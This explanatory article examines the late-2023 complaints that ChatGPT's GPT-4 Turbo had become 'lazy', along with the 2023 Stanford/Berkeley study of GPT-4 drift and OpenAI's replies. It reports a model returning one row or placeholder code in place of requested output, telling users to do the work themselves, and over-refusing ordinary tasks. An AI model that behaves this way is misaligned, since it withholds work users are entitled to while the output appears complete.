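# OpenAI's unexplained GPT-4 Turbo "laziness" of late 2023 and how an unknown cause is recorded

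## What GPT-4 Turbo was and what users meant by "lazy"

GPT-4 Turbo was a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced it on 6 November 2023 as a cheaper and more capable successor to GPT-4, released that March. By the end of the month, people who used ChatGPT for code, tables and file conversion were complaining that it had become "lazy", meaning that it no longer finished these tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in December but did not name a cause.

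Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average a little less than an English word. GPT-4 Turbo could take in 128,000 of them at once, which OpenAI equated with more than 300 pages. It cost $0.01 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.03 per 1,000 output tokens, compared with $0.03 and $0.06 for the standard GPT-4. OpenAI also claimed that it did better than earlier models on tasks that require following instructions carefully, but users would soon report nearly the opposite.

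The model could write far less than it could read. Its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. In the forum thread *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*, a developer posted the error message they got after requesting an answer of up to 6,000 tokens. The developer then found the same limit in OpenAI's documentation, beside a warning that the preview was not yet suited to production use.

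### What users called lazy

On 24 November 2023 a Reddit user described asking ChatGPT to fill in a CSV file. ChatGPT filled in one row and left the rest to the user. Sherry reported in the business magazine Inc. that members of the r/ChatGPT forum were by then calling it "unusably lazy" (*ChatGPT Is Showing Signs of Laziness*).

In most of these complaints, a "lazy" response is one that leaves out work the user asked for and the model could have done. The word here describes only the answer and doesn't imply a motive. Users applied it to four different things, only three of which fit this definition.

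ChatGPT sometimes declined tasks. Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* includes a 28 November post in which Rohit Krishnan complained that ChatGPT would not convert a file it said was too long, could not read a link and was not allowed to read a Python file. The failure to read the link may not have been laziness, because the model could not have opened it without a browsing tool. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, met a milder form of the problem when he repeated analyses he had first run in July. He wrote that GPT-4 still knew what to do but kept telling him to do the work himself.

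In the CSV case, ChatGPT instead did a sample of the work and offered it as a template. Krishnan's list includes a similar case, in which he asked for a table and got the first three lines. Ettinger, in *‘Dawg it won’t listen’*, quotes another user who found ChatGPT more resistant to tedious work and inclined to give only part of the answer. Templates are in a way the clearest evidence of laziness, since one correct row suggests that the model had understood the request and had the data.

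Programmers complained mostly about placeholder comments, such as "implement method here", in place of the requested code. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT to write the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces. The result was scattered with placeholders and to-do notes, which kept appearing after he told ChatGPT to leave them out. A placeholder is easier to miss than a refusal because the file looks complete until someone reads it closely or runs it. The problem was common enough to get its own benchmark, which Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes.

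Some answers also stop early because they reach the output limit. A table of 200 rows at 40 tokens a row needs about 8,000 tokens, so a model with a limit of 4,096 stops about halfway, probably in the middle of a row. Such an answer isn't lazy, because the model had no room to do more. ChatGPT users could usually get around this, because from May 2023 they could choose to continue a message past the limit, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A truncated answer breaks off, while a lazy one normally comes to a proper end and leaves the rest of the work to the user. Complaints rarely give enough detail to tell which happened. A Guardian column of January 2024, excerpted in Slashdot's *What is Going on With ChatGPT?*, lists stopping halfway alongside not doing the task at all and telling users to do their own research.

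A few reports don't fit neatly into any category. When Matt Wensing asked for a list of dates up to 5 May 2024, ChatGPT first asked him for details such as the number of weeks in between, which it could have worked out. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) later described "laziness" broadly, as cases where the model "doesn't complete a task", which would also include a truncated table.

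### ChatGPT and the API

Most of the complaints came from people using ChatGPT, which is not the same as using GPT-4 Turbo directly. Developers could do that through the API, which let their own software send requests to a model they named. In November 2023 the name was gpt-4-1106-preview, which refers to a snapshot, a dated version that is supposed to stay unchanged. According to OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-4 Turbo*, snapshots are meant to keep performance and behaviour consistent. OpenAI also offers aliases, which can switch from one version to another. The alias gpt-4-turbo-preview, added in January 2024, always pointed to the newest preview. A developer who called the snapshot knew which version was answering, wrote the accompanying instructions and could set a lower cap on the length of the answer.

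ChatGPT subscribers had almost no control over the model version, instructions or tools, which OpenAI chose. OpenAI also changed the product on the day it announced the model. Its post of 6 November, *Introducing GPTs*, announced that subscribers could now use image generation, web browsing and data analysis in one place, without a menu for switching between modes. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, reported that ChatGPT with GPT-4 Turbo would draw on information up to April 2023. But the release-notes entry for that day covers only custom versions of ChatGPT and names no model version, so subscribers could not use it to check which model they were using.

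Some users tried to find out by asking ChatGPT itself. In the forum thread *GPT4 cut off date is now 2023.04?* (2023), a user reported on 21 October, more than two weeks before the announcement, that ChatGPT's instructions already gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2023. The same user got September 2021 when asking in English, and another was still getting January 2022. OpenAI may have been running several versions at once, or, as one participant suspected, the model may have been wrong about itself. The thread does not establish which explanation is right, and it illustrates how little users could see.

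A bad answer in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence about the gpt-4-1106-preview snapshot, and vice versa. The snapshot can no longer be tested through the standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its shutdown date as 26 March 2026 in one table and 23 October 2026 in another, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that it was already unavailable on the earlier date.

### How each layer could shorten an answer

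The model is only one of several layers between a request and an answer. Suppose the earlier CSV request covers 60 products on a web page, with eight columns and about 40 tokens a row. The whole file needs about 2,400 tokens, which is well under the limit.

A model is defined by its weights, the numbers it learns in training. It uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. Training starts with a large amount of general text. Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers users, including how long its answers are, how readily it declines, and whether it gives a sample instead of the full output. If post-training rewarded brevity, the new model might return one row where the old one returned 60, even if nobody intended it. In a December 2023 post, which Fortune (2024) credits to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company noted that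 separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and refusal behaviour.

Because post-training changes the weights, it can explain why GPT-4 Turbo differed from GPT-4, but not why a model with fixed weights would get worse from one week to the next. An explanation for that would have to come from the other layers.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's, but users got the chatbot to print it. One version, dated 12 November 2023 and reproduced in *Tutorial Obtain GPT Prompts* (2023), begins with the model's name, its knowledge cutoff and the current date, then covers the tools. Another, from the iPhone app and dated one day earlier, is on the prompt-sharing site PromptHub. It includes the added instruction that "most of the time your lines should be a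 sentence or two", unless the request requires reasoning or a long output. A 60-row table is a long output, so the exception ought to apply. Even so, the instruction could plausibly have led the model to give some phone users a single row when the same request on a laptop produced the full file, even though the weights were identical. Mollick also noted that the mobile version gave shorter answers.

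Tools matter because the model may try to do the task with them. Both of these prompts offer a Python environment that stops a program after 60 seconds and has no internet access. The model might write a script to extract the 60 products. If the script fails or runs out of time, the answer may contain only the row that the model had already worked out without it. Rewording a tool's description could have a similar effect by leading the model to choose a worse method. Krishnan complained of something like this when ChatGPT chose the image generator although he had asked for the code interpreter.

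If the operator lowered the output limit from 4,096 tokens to 1,000, the table would simply break off after about 25 rows.

The serving system is the software and hardware that run the model for its users. It decides which machine handles each request, groups requests into batches and sets how precisely the machine stores and rounds numbers. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the response builds on whichever is chosen. One might lead to a complete file and the other to a template, a difference the user would notice. Routing can also vary between requests. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* describes a service from 2024 that sends each request to whichever data centre has the best availability. This shows that identical requests can go to different machines, though it is not evidence of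 how ChatGPT worked in November 2023.

Finally, the system samples each token at random, weighted by probability, rather than always taking the most likely one. If the full file has a 95% chance and the template 5%, one user in twenty gets the template even though nothing has changed. Developers could ask for repeatable draws through a setting called the seed, but even then OpenAI promised consistent answers only "most of the time."

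OpenAI later said that it had not updated the model since 11 November. If "the model" means the weights, this statement does not rule out changes to other parts of the system.

### Why one bad answer shows little

Suppose that 5% of answers are lazy and that this rate never changes. In July 2023 OpenAI had set the allowance for paying users at 40 GPT-4 messages every three hours, so take a user who sends 40 requests. The probability of seeing at least one lazy answer is

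1 − (1 − 0.05)^40 ≈ 0.87,

or about 87%. The probability of seeing three or more is about 32%. So nearly a third of such users would run into laziness three times or more in a single sitting, which is quite enough to convince a person that something has broken, and nothing has.

If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of at least one lazy answer rises from 87% to 98.5%. A user's report of having seen one is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely if the model got worse as if it did not, so the report is almost no evidence of a change.

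Adding up posts from many users does not help much either. Mah (2023), in *OpenAI Announces New Capabilities, Developer Products*, reported Altman's figure of 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. If only one in a hundred of them sent GPT-4 40 requests a week, and a constant 5% of the answers were lazy, there would still be two million lazy answers every week. Users would have plenty to screenshot, and how many screenshots they posted would depend a good deal on whether people were already talking about the problem.

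The calculation assumes that each request carries the same, independent risk, which is surely too simple. In Aider's tests, GPT-4 Turbo was lazy on only two or three of 133 small programming exercises, the ones with the most code. A programmer who works on large files all day will see far more lazy answers than the average suggests, and someone who asks short questions may see none. A user who moves from small jobs to large ones may then mistake a change in their own requests for a change in the model.

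Mollick's test was better than most because he repeated old requests and compared the results with those from July. He rightly called it anecdotal. A few answers on each date could differ by chance, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's tools as well as its model between July and November. Distinguishing a 10% rate of lazy answers from a 5% rate takes about 435 requests on each date, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

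## Summer 2023: the first dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

Users were complaining that GPT-4 had got worse months before GPT-4 Turbo existed. In July, Business Insider's *OpenAI executive says the company hasn't 'made GPT-4 dumber'* (2023) described weeks of complaints, in which some users called the model "lazier" as well as "dumber". Futurism quoted one user who wrote on 14 June of "a steady degradation" over the previous week or so, and VentureBeat quoted a paying subscriber who felt the model had gone from "a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". Users suspected that OpenAI had changed the training data, the learning algorithm or the infrastructure, but they had no measurements.

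In mid-July 2023, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford University and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, reported the results of putting the same questions to the March and June snapshots of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Some readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The argument that followed was mostly about what the tests had measured.

### What the study compared

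The researchers tested GPT-4 through the API, using the snapshots gpt-4-0314 for March and gpt-4-0613 for June. Their results don't cover ChatGPT, and many of the complaints were about a difference between ChatGPT and the API. The study compared only two versions, so it also can't show whether anything changed from week to week.

The first version of the paper had four tasks: recognising prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A revised version added several more, including an opinion survey and a medical licensing exam. The study later appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review, as Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, noted. These are the main results for GPT-4:

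| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, first version (primes only) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Prime numbers, revised version (primes and composites) | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with step-by-step prompt | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
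| Code that passed once the researchers removed other text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions needing several look-ups, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The results were mixed. GPT-4 got worse at identifying primes but gained about two percentage points on the visual puzzles, and GPT-3.5 improved at the primes task.

Chance does not explain the larger changes. Chen and colleagues checked this on the opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice, a control that a user comparing two screenshots lacks. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but 27% of the opinions changed between March and June.

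### The prime-number test

The prime-number result made the headlines. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the original test, in which GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. It answered 488 correctly (97.6%) in March and 12 (2.4%) in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that all 500 numbers were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 500 out of 500 without doing any arithmetic, and one that always answers "composite" (divisible by a smaller number other than 1) would score zero. If a model that can't identify primes changed its habitual answer from "prime" to "composite", its score would fall from perfect to zero with no change in skill.

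Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers as well. Each was the product of two primes, both above 30, so that a model could not succeed by, say, looking at the last digit. One such number is 1,147, or 31 × 37. To find that it isn't prime, one has to try the primes in order until 31 divides it.

GPT-4 mostly skipped that work. When asked about 19,997, the March version listed the possible divisors up to 139 and, without showing any division, answered that none of them divided the number and that it was prime. The answer was right, but the same routine would give an equally confident wrong answer for 1,147. On the 500 composites, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four models, including both versions of GPT-3.5, to be "equally awful".

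The revised paper cites this critique and tests composites too, and its figures are 84% for March and 51% for June. The snapshots were the same ones, so it was the test that had changed. Suppose that half of the revised questions were about primes and that the scores on primes stayed where they were. The scores on composites, x for March and y for June, then follow:

(97.6% + x) / 2 = 84%, so x ≈ 70%

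(2.4% + y) / 2 = 51%, so y ≈ 99.6%

The June figure of 51% is close to the 50% that a program would get by always answering "composite". This suggests that the model wasn't distinguishing primes from composites at all, which is a better description of it than the fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, which looks like the loss of a skill.

The March figure is harder for the critics to explain. If the March version almost always answered "prime", it too should have scored about 50%, not 84%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. About 82% of composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded these easy cases. The revised paper includes a March answer about one of them, 4,323, which is 3 × 1,441. GPT-4 worked out 1,441 correctly, but then said there was a remainder and called 4,323 prime. So it could miss even an easy factor,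 but if the estimate of 70% is about right, it usually didn't. If so, "equally awful" is fair only for hard composites, because the March version did better on ordinary ones with this prompt.

### Formatting and other measurement artifacts

At least most of the first prime-number result is a measurement artifact, an apparent change that comes from the method of measurement and not from the thing measured. The code test contained another artifact.

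Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically, and sent each answer straight to the checker. The June version put three backticks before and after its code, which are marks that chat windows use to format code. They aren't valid Python, so the checker rejected programs that were otherwise correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the paper had not evaluated whether the code itself was correct. When the researchers removed the extra text for the revised version, the June score rose from 10% to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%.

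The test gives no sign that GPT-4 had got worse at programming. Its score rose from 52% to 70%, but that is only 26 problems against 35, and with samples this small a gap of that size would come up by chance about one time in fifteen, so it is not safe to conclude that the model had improved. The formatting change was still a real fault, because the prompt had asked for the code only, and software that ran the answer directly would have stopped working.

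The same kind of artifact could favour the June version. In the test of questions that need several look-ups, GPT-4 worked inside an agent, a program that lets a model search Wikipedia and requires its replies in a fixed format. In one example the March version found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, and the agent returned an error. At least some of the rise from 1.2% to 37.8% therefore reflects better formatting rather than more knowledge, so the rise needs the same caution as the fall in the code score.

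The revised paper also argues that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, but some of the evidence has a similar weakness. When the researchers asked for "yes" or "no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version did use the brackets but consistently capitalised the first letter, which counted as a failure. Their test of whether GPT-4 would leave out "sorry" and "as an AI model" when told to is more persuasive, because users would notice the failure. Compliance on that test fell from 74% to 19%.

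### Behaviour and capability

More broadly, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour. A model has a capability if some prompt can get it to do the task, and its behaviour is what it does with a given prompt. They argued that a chatbot gets its capabilities mainly from the long, expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later step that developers carry out regularly, can bring out or suppress those capabilities. Behaviour should therefore change a good deal between versions while capability changes little, and they found nothing in the paper that contradicted this.

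On the opinion survey, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June, when it would say instead that it had no personal opinions. The drop is easy to interpret as a change in its willingness to answer rather than a loss of ability to choose from a list.

In the revision, the researchers added a harder case, in which GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. Without an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 27% right in March and 32% in June. With the instruction, it got 83.6% right in March and 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that the range contained exactly one happy number.

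This is stronger evidence than the prime-number test. The March version gained 56.6 percentage points from the instruction, which suggests that writing out the steps helped it calculate, while the June version gained almost nothing. Users who relied on that instruction had lost something useful. But the June version often ignored the instruction, so the result doesn't establish that it could no longer do the calculation. Showing that would require using a different wording to get it to write out the steps, and finding that it still failed. In an October 2023 summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that slightly different prompts would restore the capability.

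This defence has limits. However many prompts fail, someone can always suggest another, and a capability that no user manages to bring out is of little use. The critics also claimed only that there was "no evidence" of a loss, which is weaker than evidence that there was no loss. They accepted that a change in behaviour and a loss of capability can look the same to a user, whose working methods fail either way. The distinction matters for the later complaints because a lazy response is, by definition, one that omits work the model could have done. Proof that GPT-4 Turbo could still write a complete file would not have answered complaints that it was writing only half of one.

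The study still shows that two versions of a model OpenAI offered under the same name responded very differently to identical prompts, which is a narrower finding than the headlines suggested but not a trivial one. The June version answered fewer sensitive questions and explained its refusals less, and the average response in that test fell from more than 600 characters to about 140. Its answers to the programming problems, however, were 20% longer. Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

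The study does not establish a cause. Zou suggested to Fortune (2023) that tuning a model for some tasks can harm it on others. Kapoor guessed that fine-tuning had exposed GPT-4 to fewer primes and more composites. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that new safety limits might have made GPT-4 less talkative about primes as a side effect. None of the three could see how OpenAI had trained the model, and the company declined to comment on the paper to Scientific American.

 

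### OpenAI's replies and the selective-noticing explanation

OpenAI had answered the users before the study came out. On 13 July Peter Welinder, its vice president of product, denied on Twitter that the company had made GPT-4 "dumber" and claimed that each new version was smarter than the last. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reproduces the post, in which he also tentatively suggested that people were noticing faults they had missed earlier because they were using the model more. He asked for examples of decline and promised that OpenAI would investigate. When one reply showed GPT-4 getting the answer right only at the second attempt, he attributed this to a bug.

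OpenAI was more guarded a week later, after the study. In a 20 July update to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), it wrote that most of its metrics had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and that its evaluation methodology "isn't perfect". It also assured developers that a named snapshot would not change in ways that affected its output, and extended access to the March version until at least June 2024. The update doesn't strictly contradict Welinder, because a model can get better on average and worse at one person's job. But OpenAI did concede that it could release a version with faults its own tests had missed. Business Insider reported that Zaharia had raised the same worry on 19 July, when he asked how well developers themselves can detect such losses.

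Welinder's hypothesis is plausible, and a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If 5% of answers are faulty throughout and a new user spots one fault in five, 1% of answers seem bad to that user. If the user spots four in five after three months of heavy use, the apparent rate has quadrupled to 4%, even though the model has not changed. The programmer Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, but he criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

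None of this shows that selective noticing caused the complaints, but usage records could test it. If people notice more problems as they gain experience, complaints should rise with each person's hours of use, and people in their first week of use should be as satisfied in July as in April. If the model got worse, new and experienced users should both become less satisfied around the date of the change. Only OpenAI had these records, and it gave no such figures in its two replies.

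Outsiders could run a blind comparison instead. Heavy users would supply their own prompts and judge answers from the March and June snapshots without knowing which was which. If the apparent decline came only from selective noticing, they should show no preference for March. The method works only if the old version is still available, which is less of a problem with models whose weights anyone can download. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, audited twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, of open-source chat models.

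Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, offered something close to a blind comparison of GPT-4 versions. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated the March version 1201 and the June version 1152. That 49-point gap means voters would prefer the March version about 57% of the time. Welinder's hypothesis does not predict this modest preference, since the voters did not know which version they were judging.

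The organisers were cautious because the votes came from different periods. The site had switched from the March version to the June one at the end of June, so the visitors, their questions and the competing models could all have changed. The organisers then put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well. This makes it less likely that a change of audience alone explains the result. Selective noticing could still partly explain the complaints, since a model can get slightly worse while its users also become harder to please.

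The ratings also don't measure laziness in particular. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in the same table, with a rating of 1217, in the weeks when ChatGPT users were complaining that it left their work unfinished.

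## November and December 2023: the reports, OpenAI's replies and the causes they left open

OpenAI had defended GPT-4 against complaints in July 2023, but in December it conceded that something was wrong. The company's ChatGPT account on X wrote that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November, had not made it lazy on purpose and was looking into a fix. It did not name a cause. Users and journalists proposed many, and OpenAI's statement is evidence against some of them.

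### The first reports

The Reddit user posted about the CSV file on 24 November, 18 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Krishnan and Mollick posted their complaints on 28 November, and Wensing complained the same week. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another of Wensing's requests, for roughly 50 lines of code. ChatGPT wrote a few examples and suggested that he use them as a template.

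These dates show when people complained, which may be well after the change itself, and few users dated the change. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot* reports that Eric Hartford asked for a streaming client in the programming language Kotlin, got a list of steps instead, and claimed that ChatGPT would have written the code a few weeks earlier. The user who opened the forum thread *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* dated the trouble to DevDay, the 6 November conference where OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Another participant thought it had begun after some denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overload a website) and had got worse over the previous two weeks. A complaint in the thread *Anger and discouragement towards OpenAI* also dates the trouble from the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Mollick had compared his results with July's, so his test can't show whether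 the change came in November or as early as August.

Most of these guesses point to early November, about three weeks before the wave of posts. They are weak evidence for that date, because anyone looking for a cause already knew when DevDay had been. The word "lazy" doesn't help date the change either, since it was already in use in June. The Daily Dot found a Reddit question from that month, "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" One user replied that OpenAI had dumbed the model down to save money, and another said they had seen this post before.

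### What OpenAI and its employees wrote

OpenAI employees were the first to acknowledge the problem. Digital Trends reported that one answered Dobos's complaint about placeholders by offering to forward examples to the development team. On 1 December, OpenAI employee Will Depue wrote on X that the company was "working on fixing a recent laziness issue". Jeffrey quotes the post in *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*. Depue mentioned laziness separately from "over-refusals", which he said OpenAI definitely had problems with. He attributed both to the repeated adjustments needed to serve so many uses at once, an explanation that would fit nearly any fault in the product.

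Matsakis reported on the same day that two OpenAI employees had publicly attributed at least some of the problems to a known software bug. The article does not quote them or identify the bug, so it is hard to tell what they meant by the word. If they meant a bug in the ordinary sense, such as a wrong setting, OpenAI knew the cause of part of the laziness a week before it wrote to users about unpredictable models. But they may have used the word loosely, for any unwanted behaviour the company planned to fix, in which case they told users no more than Depue did.

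OpenAI issued its own statement at 04:24 UTC on 8 December, the evening of 7 December in San Francisco. The statement is 33 words long, and each part commits OpenAI to something different.

OpenAI (2023) began with "we've heard all your feedback about GPT4 getting lazier!", then called the behaviour unintentional and said it was looking into a fix. It is fair to read the post as an admission that the problem was real, though OpenAI gave no idea of how common it was. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, took the opening line as accepting only that people had complained, and noted that OpenAI had not indicated whether the complaints convinced it. That seems too strict, because it would be odd for OpenAI to call the behaviour unintentional and look into a fix if it doubted that there was anything to fix, and Depue had already written of a laziness issue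 without qualification.

OpenAI then wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th". This is the only claim in the post that can be checked, and only by OpenAI.

OpenAI denied that it had meant to make the model lazy, writing "this certainly isn't intentional". The denial does not rule out laziness as a side effect of a deliberate change. For example, it would still be true if OpenAI had trained the model to be concise so that it would cost less to run, and the training had gone too far.

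OpenAI ended by saying that "model behavior can be unpredictable" and that it was looking into fixing the problem. The first remark is about models in general, and a company might write it if it had no idea what had happened or if it had a suspicion it did not want to publish yet. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI "isn't sure why" the model had become lazy, and Jeffrey wrote that the developers were "puzzled". Both are reasonable inferences, but OpenAI never wrote in its December posts that it did not know the cause.

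### The follow-up posts

The statement baffled some readers, one of whom asked how a model could start behaving differently if nobody had changed anything. OpenAI replied the same day, in a post that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces, that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself since Nov 11th". It said that differences in behaviour can be subtle, that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

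More posts followed, at least two of them on 9 December. In one, OpenAI said that separate training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models. CIO Dive quotes its preface to that remark, that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process". OpenAI also said that it tests a new model with offline evaluations, which score the model's answers to a stored set of questions, and online A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. It then tries to decide whether the new version is an improvement for real users. It asked people to keep sending feedback to help with what it called a "dynamic evaluation problem".

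In these posts, OpenAI came close to explaining the laziness. A training run can produce a model that is better overall but lazier on some requests. Tests might then show the overall improvement, and users might notice the laziness only a few weeks after release. But OpenAI described this as something that can happen to chat models in general, and did not say that it had happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

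The story is plausible arithmetically. Suppose that requests for long pieces of code make up 2% of all requests, and that the old version was lazy on 5% of them and the new one is lazy on 30%. On everything else, both are lazy 5% of the time. The new version's overall rate is then

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%.

To detect a rise in lazy answers from 5% to 5.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, OpenAI would need about 31,000 answers from each version. If it looked only at requests for long code, it would need about 35. A company with 100 million weekly users could collect 31,000, so the sample size needed is no excuse for missing the rise. But someone has to think of counting lazy answers. An A/B test that records which version people like better could clearly favor the new model if it does better on the 98% of requests that aren't for long code.

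### What happened on 11 November

OpenAI's claim implies that it updated the model on 11 November or shortly before. OpenAI did not say what the update was, and its public records are little help in identifying it.

The ChatGPT release notes have no entry for that day. The next entry after 6 November is for 21 November, when OpenAI made voice conversations available to free users. The gap shows little, because by then the notes no longer covered this kind of change. OpenAI had used them in December 2022 to announce that ChatGPT was less likely to refuse questions, and in January 2023 to announce that it was more factually accurate. But between GPT-4's arrival in ChatGPT in March 2023 and the end of November, no entry describes a change in how GPT-4 answers. OpenAI probably made such changes in that time, and Matsakis noted that it did not disclose the fine-tuning adjustments it made to its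 models.

The API snapshot gpt-4-1106-preview is named for 6 November. Unless OpenAI broke its July assurance about named snapshots, the update of 11 November affected something other than that snapshot.

The 11 November update may have been the end of the move to GPT-4 Turbo. Crouse reported that ChatGPT would begin using the new model on 6 November in a gradual rollout, and five days is a plausible length for one. Or OpenAI may have put a slightly different version into ChatGPT on 11 November, with some extra post-training, while API customers kept the 6 November snapshot. In that case, complaints about ChatGPT and complaints about the snapshot would concern different weights. OpenAI's staff may also have used "updated the model" to mean a smaller change, such as a new system prompt. The system prompts that users extracted on 11 and 12 November can't settle this, because they don't show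 whether the instructions had just changed.

The end of the rollout is the simplest explanation, because it doesn't require an event that OpenAI didn't announce. But it fits the wording awkwardly, since a company that had just switched its subscribers to a new model would more naturally write that it had released the model than updated it.

### What "not updated" rules out

If the claim is true, and "the model" means the weights, then no training after 11 November can explain the laziness. That would rule out the popular idea that ChatGPT was getting lazier as it learned, since a model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from its conversations. According to Digital Trends, many users wondered whether GPT-4 was getting lazier as OpenAI continued to train it. A participant in *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* suggested that the program would become lazy if the humans it learned from did.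 Jeffrey described the winter-break hypothesis in similar terms, as if ChatGPT had learned from talking to people that late November is a time to relax. The usual form of that hypothesis doesn't require ChatGPT to learn from conversations, because it relies on older training data and the date in the system prompt.

The 11 November update or GPT-4 Turbo's earlier training may have made the model lazy. OpenAI could also have changed the system prompt, the tools, the output limit or the serving system at any time without changing the weights.

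OpenAI could even have changed which model a subscriber was using, since a gradual rollout or an A/B test moves people from one finished version to another. If OpenAI moved a subscriber from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo on 20 November, that person would have seen ChatGPT change overnight, although nobody had updated either model since the 11th. This might explain why the complaints gathered in the last week of the month, but OpenAI's posts don't give an end date for the rollout, so there is no way to tell. Some subscribers may also have had the new model early, because one saw its April 2023 knowledge cutoff in ChatGPT on 21 October.

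### The proposed causes and what each predicts

The explanations in the table differ on when the laziness should have begun, whether API users should have seen it too, and what should happen when a developer sends the same requests to gpt-4-1106-preview week after week.

| Proposed cause | Date of onset | ChatGPT and the API | A fixed snapshot over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training before 11 November | The day each user moved to the new version | Both, if they share the weights | Lazy from the first day, at a steady rate |
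| Distillation to cut cost | The day each user moved to the new version | Both | Lazy and less capable from the first day, at a steady rate |
| New system prompt or tools | The day of the change, possibly after 11 November | ChatGPT only | No change |
| Lower output limit | The day of the change | Only the product with the new limit | No change, unless the API's limit also fell |
| Serving system | Any day, perhaps when demand was highest | One or both, depending on what they share | The rate can rise or fall |
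| Deliberate saving of computation | Any day, most likely when capacity ran short | Mainly ChatGPT, because API customers pay by the token | No change, unless OpenAI saved through the weights or the serving system |
| Changed use | Gradual, after the new features of 6 November | Wherever people took on bigger tasks | No change on the same requests |
| Selective noticing | No real onset; complaints follow publicity | Both | No change |

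Several causes could have acted together, and a cost-cutting motive could have worked through almost any of the technical changes above it.

### Causes in the model

SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* argues that the switch to GPT-4 Turbo was the most reasonable explanation, but notes that OpenAI had not explicitly mentioned upgrading ChatGPT to it. Crouse's report of the rollout supports this explanation more strongly than SlashGear allowed. Krishnan blamed safety training in particular. OpenAI's posts about uneven training runs also point towards post-training, but don't name it as the cause.

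The best evidence comes from the API, which doesn't use ChatGPT's system prompt. In the forum thread *GPT-4 turbo API is lazy by default?*, a Python programmer who mostly used the API complained that the model would write one example of a pattern and leave the rest to the user, which is the same complaint as the one about the CSV file. Aider's tests also found lazy answers in the API. In *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, another developer judged the snapshot worse than GPT-4 because it was wordier and more repetitive and often stopped mid-sentence. This complaint adds little, since being wordy is hardly being lazy and an answer that stops mid-sentence has probably hit a limit.

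A handful of reports show that ChatGPT's instructions and tools can't be the whole explanation, though they can't show that the API and ChatGPT were equally lazy. The post-training explanation also has to account for the delay of about three weeks between the start of the rollout and the complaints. A slow rollout could explain the delay, as could the time it takes to notice such problems, which OpenAI mentioned.

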